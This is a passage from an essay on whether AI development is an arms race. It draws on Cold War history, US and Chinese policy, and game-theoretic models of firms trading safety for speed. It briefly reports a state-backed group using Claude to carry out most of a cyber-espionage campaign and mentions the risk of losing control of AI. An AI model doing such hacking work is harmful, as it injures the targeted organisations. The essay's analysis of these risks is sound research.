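| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear plans at the RAND Corporation, later put the true number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. American estimates fell so far mainly because of satellite photographs, which first became available in August 1960. Until then the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had given the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy had argued unsuccessfully for much lower ones.

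A mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles helped to start an arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. His defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that it didn't exist, but the administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In autumn 1961 it also announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to close the American lead.

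The third case was also an AI race. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason logically at high speed, understand speech and translate languages. Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips at the time, so the plan frightened people. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan could dominate the computer industry and calling for a national response.

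The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help command a fleet at sea. DARPA had wanted such a programme anyway, and the Japanese project helped it win Congress's support.

This time the rival's ambition was real and public. The mistake was to think that Japan could achieve it. The project ended in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million, with working parallel computers that hardly anyone wanted, because ordinary machines had become faster and cheaper in the meantime. The American programme missed most of its goals too. Its vehicle managed slow trips along a road in good conditions, and DARPA moved much of the money to faster general-purpose computers. Both countries had been racing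 toward machines that nobody could build with the methods of the time. (Today's AI models do most of what the Japanese planners promised.)

American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Through much of the 1960s American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. Judging a rival's progress is difficult in AI too. In 2022 the Bulletin drew on Cold War history when it called some of the warnings about a Chinese "AI gap" frothy, and it pointed to America's lead in chips, research and talent. The lead in chips has lasted, but the best Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones.

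### Does AI fit the definition?

Some of the competition in AI clearly counts as an arms race, because it is military and responds to a rival. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after defence officials and contractors had spent years warning about China. Analysts disagree about whether the term fits frontier AI as a whole. In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned against zero-sum thinking about a technology from which the United States and China can both gain. Heather Roff argued in 2019 that the arms race framing misrepresents what countries are doing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, took up Roff's argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

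The critics base much of their case on features that set AI apart from ships and missiles. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) lists several, including opacity, rapid diffusion and the dominant role of private companies.

The most visible difference from earlier races is the role of companies. Krupp and Vickers were private firms too, but they built battleships when a navy ordered them. The leading AI developers raise money from investors and customers, and they build without waiting for orders from a defence ministry. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, University of Cambridge, 2026) describes these companies as in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and calls it tempting but misleading to assume that their countries are in the same kind of fight.

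That is a fair account of motives, but the Chinese government has to worry about what American models can do, whoever paid for them. Ferguson notes that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude alongside Palantir's Maven targeting system in the war against Iran. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of software flaws, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observed that a single private firm could now produce offensive cyber capability beyond what states can achieve. A company can unintentionally create a military advantage that its government can then use.

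Scharre puts more weight on AI's breadth. He argues that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, so countries may be in a technology race to adopt it across their economies. The history he recounts shows how much such a race can matter for military power. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 percent, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

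A general-purpose technology can still end up mostly in weapons. Ferguson compares two products of nuclear fission, the world's roughly 12,300 nuclear warheads and its 436 working power reactors. The physicists of 1939 foresaw both uses, but the bomb came first by several years. The two counts aren't directly comparable, and the reactors supply a useful share of the world's electricity, but the comparison shows that promising civilian uses don't prevent an arms race.

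CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that AI is software with many uses, and so predicts many AI arms races among many countries, and even some armed groups, instead of a single contest between the United States and China. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. For example, two air forces may well be racing to build autonomous drones while their countries' hospitals use AI without competing.

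The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The White House compared the contest with the space race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The space race had a clear end, landing on the Moon, whereas military AI capabilities continue to accumulate. Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want this should say so.

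The objection that AI development has no finish line weakens the comparison with the Moon race but not the one with battleships, because arms races have no finish line either. The objection also holds only if superintelligence is not a finish line. Arbel and Tokson admit that an AI able to improve itself might gain a durable lead. They doubt that it would, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because electricity and factories would still limit progress. This is the least secure part of their argument, since nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does most AI research.

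Their argument that AI spreads quickly is stronger. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Smaller countries benefit too. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes open models as the main way for them to get modern AI.

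Earlier weapons also spread, but more slowly. Germany took years to build a fleet of dreadnoughts, and the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb. Some technologies hardly spread. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten know-how. AI depends on these chips, so part of the American advantage may be much harder to copy than the models are.

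What does copying do to a race? Richardson's equations can give a rough answer. Let *x* and *y* now stand for the AI capability of two countries with the same reaction *k*, cost *a* and grievance *g*. A is ahead, and B also gains by copying, at a rate *s* times A's lead:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g + s(x − y)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how A's lead, *D* = *x* − *y*, changes:

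dD/dt = −(a + k + s)D

The lead shrinks faster when *s* is larger. With a = 0.5 and k = 1, as in a runaway race, it halves in 0.46 units of time without copying and in 0.28 units if s = 1. Adding the equations gives the growth of the total:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + 2g + sD

As *D* shrinks, the total grows at the rate *k* − *a*, as it would without copying. In this model, leaks shorten leads without slowing the race. They could slow it only if the leader noticed that its lead never lasted and lost interest in paying for one, as Arbel and Tokson hope. But the leader might just as easily respond with secrecy.

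AI strength is also hard to measure. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that a country can easily fake an AI advance, and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not exist. Khrushchev's boasts had that effect. Rendall and colleagues think this uncertainty could lead to war, because both governments may expect to win.

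The missile gap suggests some caution about this point, though. Missiles are easy to count in principle, but the American estimate in 1960 was wrong by more than a hundred. Outsiders know more about Chinese AI, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, which American analysts could not do with Soviet missiles. Several groups run such tests, and their estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ by months. The larger uncertainty is about models that companies or governments keep private, and it may be greater for Beijing, since the strongest American labs have more to hide.

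The last difference, and the one with the weakest precedent, is that the danger could come from building superintelligence, and it would fall on the winner too. In earlier races the danger came from using the weapons or from accidents with them. The researcher Katja Grace rejects the arms race comparison because of this difference. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly could not, and the work went on. No one can do a similar calculation for a superintelligent AI, because there is no agreed theory of how such a system would behave.

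A government could know all this and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has already accepted a lesser risk for the sake of speed. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

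AI development fits the definition of an arms race least well in how the rivals react to each other. If China stopped all AI work tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another and would probably slow down very little. But American limits on chip exports to China would lose their purpose, and the Pentagon would find its AI budget harder to defend. Most of frontier AI is therefore a technology race among companies, and the arms race is in its military uses and in what the American and Chinese governments do to help their own side or hold back the other.

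### Two lessons from the Cold War

In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI suggests that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest historical parallel. Ferguson likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that China has good reason to be afraid, because the American government openly seeks dominance in AI, American companies have had hacking tools that China lacked, and President Trump shows less restraint than Harry Truman did. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might respond by moving early to control Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He therefore wants the United States and China to agree quickly to limit AI.

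Ferguson calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect", and its timing is one weakness. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, while a Chinese model matched much of what Mythos Preview could do after about five months. Another weakness is in his case for early talks. He expects China to want limits now because it is behind and so exposed to attack. But the Soviet Union was in the same position in the 1950s and, as Ferguson notes, refused to discuss limits until it had caught up.

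Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They borrow Colin Gray's idea from the 1970s that the arms race is about politics. On this view, the United States and China compete in AI because they want different world orders, and no agreement about technology will change that. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, as they say the Soviet Union did, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips, tools and talent.

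Yet the same article calls treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industry. (According to a note at the end, the authors had Claude write most of the section containing this passage.) Dodge and Hochberg therefore agree with Scharre about what AI is but disagree with him about what drives the competition.

In Richardson's terms, Dodge and Hochberg believe that grievance, *g*, is large, and they fear that China will take advantage of restraint. Ferguson worries more about reaction, *k*, and fears a spiral in which China lashes out because it is frightened. Which of them is right depends on what China wants, not on whether AI is called an arms race.

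### Who says there is a race

American politicians of both parties say China is trying to win the AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The original project may be a poor model, because Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had no comparable program. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Vice President Vance has suggested that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

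Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, argues in his essay "The most dangerous fiction" that people associated with the United States have almost entirely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

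"When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the origins of the story of an AI race with China. One of them retold its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American worries began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used the Chinese threat to argue against regulating facial recognition. When the White House asked for comments on its action plan in 2025, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

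Companies use the arms race story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. The stated goal has also changed between administrations. Some officials under President Biden thought the race was to AGI and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close, and his colleague David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

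The claim that countries are racing can be true even if it serves the interests of the people making it. The Air Force benefited from claims of a missile gap, but it took photographs to disprove them. *Transformer* grants that some people who warn about China are sincere. Still, the American government has not always acted as though it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the government were racing to build superintelligence. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, even though some people believed one had started.

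### What China is trying to do

China's published plans give little support to the idea that its government is racing to AGI. *Transformer* reviews the main ones. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest account of national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has one cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, much as Scharre does. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which less strongly suggests a machine that can replace people.

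How Beijing uses its chips is better evidence of its aims than its plans, which can mislead. A government rushing to reach AGI with a limited supply of chips would probably concentrate them in a few very large projects, but *Transformer* finds no concerted move to do so. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body to learn about the physical world.

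Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and announced a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, with AGI as a step along the way. In his roadmap, AI first learns to reason from what people have written, then uses tools to act in the world on people's behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses humans. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

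The last stage of the roadmap is close to what American writers call an intelligence explosion, so Wu's speech is evidence against the claim that only Americans think this way. But Alibaba sells computing power, and a speech about superintelligence helps to sell it, just as Altman's warnings about China helped OpenAI. It is also unclear how much the roadmap reveals about the state. In 2020 Beijing halted a share sale by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, days before it was due. Beijing could adopt Alibaba's plans for superintelligence or block them just as abruptly.

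Those who believe China is racing to build AGI also point to its hostility. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing is planning to invade Taiwan. They also cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work of spying on about thirty organisations. Roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. The campaign is good evidence of rivalry and of a willingness to use AI in it, but weak evidence of a drive for AGI, since a country can spy on its rivals with existing models.

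China may also be holding back out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told *Transformer* that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese labs would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. If that is the main reason, the labs could quickly change course once they had more chips. On the whole, the evidence favours the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is competing hard in AI but does not yet appear set on reaching superintelligence first. But most of this evidence is public, and anyone who relied on public evidence in early 1949 would have been badly wrong about the Soviet bomb.

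### How the belief could make itself true

Even a false belief in a race can start one. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a separate danger from the race itself, and worried that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms race narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and adds new ones.

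The mechanism is the security dilemma. American officials come to believe that China is racing to build AGI, so they spend more, loosen rules and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials see a rival that openly seeks dominance and is trying to hold their country back, so they put more effort into AI. The Americans take this as proof that they were right. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, talk of a race makes each less confident that the other will hold back. Once that confidence falls far enough, both will race even though neither wanted to.

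Domestic politics can also drive the competition. In a collection of essays introduced by the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the war historian Lawrence Freedman describes how pressures at home can lock states into competition as firmly as any real need. Another contributor, Verity Harding, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks the arms race label encourages nationalism and pushes smaller countries aside. The school's essay on economic security adds that the label makes those countries feel they must choose between two camps, when they would do better to work out which chips, data and software they depend on.

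There is some evidence that American talk of a race has effects in China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI action plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But this is only one remark, and nobody has shown that American rhetoric changed what the Chinese government spends or builds. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about the government's goals, it would have pushed ahead anyway.

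American actions have probably mattered more than American words. The Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and the case for Chinese self-sufficiency has been easier to make ever since. Rendall and colleagues cited the lack of Cold War levels of secrecy and technology control as a sign that no race to superintelligence had begun. In October 2026 Beijing drafted its own export controls on AI technology, which CNAS described as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Beijing may be responding to four years of American controls, or it may have decided that China now has technology worth protecting.

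## Models of developers who trade safety for speed

Several companies are racing to build AGI, whether or not governments are, and their competition can become a race to the bottom on safety. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of how developers, which can be companies or states, trade safety for speed. Researchers can use these models to study what leads developers to take risks and whether a remedy such as more openness would help or hurt, but not to determine how dangerous AI is.

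### A race decided by one choice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams that each decide once how careful to be, after which one of them builds the first very powerful AI. The rules are short:

- Capability. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
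- Winning. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- Disaster. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Payoffs. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is *enmity*. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

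Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, skill usually decides the race, but if μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.0, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, it would score 0.4, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.6. B would want to, because winning that way is worth almost 0.6 to it and a safe win by A is worth only 0.5. So A has to be less careful. If A's safety level is *s*, B must lower its own to *s* − 0.4 to match A's score. Winning at that level is worth *s* − 0.4 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.8, so B then has no reason to cut safety further to win. A therefore chooses 0.8 and wins narrowly, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

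In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity. A gap of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would lower the safety level to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

The teams behave differently if they know less. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own AI yields *s* on average and a rival's yields *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth *se* to the team. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance that its AI fails rises by ε. The gain equals the loss when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*). A similar calculation covers teams that know only their own capability. The last column applies the results to team A, with μ = 2.

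| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 0% |
| Only their own | *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)) | 7% |
| Everyone's | gap/*e* | 20% |

A single pair of teams could be unusual, so the next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability | Disaster if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
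|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

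Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise the danger. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to assume that it may well win, in which case lower safety would hurt it. A team that knows only that it is weak itself expects to lose, so it risks little by being reckless and might win that way. But it can win only if every other team is weak too, which becomes rare as the range of capability widens. When every team knows all the others' capabilities, the danger comes from the top two being close, which is much more common than all of them being weak. But in the last row of the table, where skill matters less and enmity is moderate, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge because some teams learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

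Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge. They also see a case for secrecy when enmity is high, but note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Later work supports the concern about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. Antitrust policy usually tries to prevent mergers between leading companies, so it may conflict with safety here.

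### Luck, waiting and regulation

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put it back in. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

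More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of victory more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is harmful. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, two states that learn they are level gain little from recklessness, because luck will probably decide the race. States that learn they are far apart still take fewer risks. The 2013 warning about openness therefore holds for races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

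Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as much of frontier AI is. They also point out that American physicists began to conceal their results on nuclear fission around 1940, as a bomb began to look achievable. That fits the model, but the start of the war also gave the physicists good reason for secrecy.

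*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the state that is behind can hold back in equilibrium if each deployment of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster between about 17 and 20 percent. Below 17 percent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that lowers the risk from 18 to 16 percent therefore makes each deployment safer but the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It disappears once the technology is safe enough, or when enmity is so high that both states would have deployed the most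 powerful version anyway. The percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration.

Their other main result is that when enmity is high, the most dangerous rival may be one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning if it takes more risk, so the closest races may not be the worst. A rival that catches up can be more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In the 2013 model, a close rival doesn't have this option because there is no time to learn. China, whose best models are some months behind, might be in the dangerous position, but only if it thinks an American victory would be very bad for it.

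Regulation can also help or hurt, depending on how close developers are to the prize. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers who tend to copy whatever behaviour has paid best. If the prize is close, those who ignore safety win. Enforcing safety then helps if the risk is high enough that society would prefer caution, but if the risk is low, it only delays useful technology. If the prize is far away, developers may be more cautious than is good for society. A regulator would therefore need to know how close the prize is, and people who work in AI disagree widely about that.

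### Two firms that can slow down

This leaves open whether rivals could slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. In September Amodei called publicly for pacing, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. That month the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

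At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the grievance term in Richardson's equations). There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard λ, the rate at which disasters arrive, may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

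Until then, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profits at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety boundary. If both pace, moving at speed *g* forever, there is never any risk and their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). Per unit of current profit, this is worth

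P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms face the hazard:

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

This second formula assumes a constant hazard. For a hazard that changes, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Comparing the two formulas, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

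If α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, then P is 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 and R is 1/(0.1 + λ). The two are equal when the hazard λ is 0.1. If time is measured in years, that is about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither side would gain by cheating. The comparison above does not prove this, because mutual restraint is also better for both sides than mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race anyway. In this model, the rival sees the cheating at once and can race too, so the cheat never gets a useful lead and both end up racing, which is worth R. Cheating therefore brings no gain as long as R is no more than P, so the equilibrium cutoff for pacing is also 0.1.

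Racing has a cutoff of its own. Imagine a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing from full speed to *g* at the safety boundary, the leader avoids risk for a while, but its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25. When both firms slow down, each loses only 0.1, because the rival's slowdown gives back (1 − *g*)β, or 0.15. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25, and beyond that point permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. That leaves three regions:

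| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

Below 0.1 the firms are in deadlock. Between 0.1 and 0.25 they face something like a trust dilemma, so talks and public commitments could do the most good in this range. Above 0.25 the danger alone is enough to restrain the firms.

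So a more dangerous technology is easier to pace, as long as the firms know that it is dangerous. The lowest region is worrying for the same reason. At a hazard of 0.05 the firms race forever, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years is 63 percent. The firms accept a risk that most other people would not, because they discount the future heavily and count only their own profits.

Faster progress on safety also helps, because developers then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and at a hazard of 0.2 only pacing remains an equilibrium. Greater patience has a similar effect if the hazard rises during the race, because the worst risks come later.

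A pause does not remove risk from models that already exist, so an agreement that would have held at the start may be impossible two years later. If both firms race past the safety boundary at a hazard of 0.2 and then stop, they still face the risk while they wait for safety to catch up. With these numbers, the wait is worthwhile only if they have been racing for less than about 1.6 years. After that, two tied firms keep racing even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

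### Hidden models

AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between reaching a capability and deploying it. In their model, the rival sees the new capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create risk.

A firm can then race in secret for a time *L* before its rival notices, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can retaliate by racing too, which hurts the cheat, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed. The cheat therefore keeps earning extra profits from its lead until a disaster happens.

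At a hazard of 0.2 in the example above, cheating is worth 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15*L*). This exceeds the 5 that a firm gets from pacing once the lag *L* passes about 4.6 years, so pacing remains an equilibrium at any shorter lag. At a hazard of 0.12, the limit is only about eight months. Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, but so is racing together, because neither firm can count on the other noticing if it slows down. These lengths of time depend on invented numbers, but for real companies too, hidden progress does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

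Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. They name METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A firm that reveals its unreleased models gives up the chance to cheat, but a rival may then be willing to slow down.

### When knowledge tempts and when it restrains

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals can raise the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding progress makes restraint harder. Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of race. In a one-shot race, a team can use what it knows about a rival only to work out whether cutting corners would bring victory, which it would if the rival is close. In a continuing race, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the rival knows this in advance. Knowledge then makes the threat to respond credible,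 as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

AI companies can learn from public tests how capable their rivals are, but they learn much less about what those rivals are doing now. Epoch AI's scores show Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be almost level, which is the position where cutting safety is most tempting in a one-shot race. The scores reveal little about which models each company is training in private, which a company would need to know to respond to a rival that cheats. For anyone who wants companies to slow down, early sight of training runs would be more useful than another ranking of released models.

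*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop racing for good. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival followed.

They then added doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. In their example, each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and a 92 percent chance that it will race whatever happens. If news that one firm has stopped takes an average of 2.5 units of time to reach the other, two rational firms can still agree to stop on a set date. With a delay of 1 unit they cannot, because the news arrives soon enough that each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. With a delay of 0.5 units they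 can again agree to stop, because a rational rival would follow so quickly that a firm gains by going first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse before a larger one makes them better, at least when trust is low but not absent.

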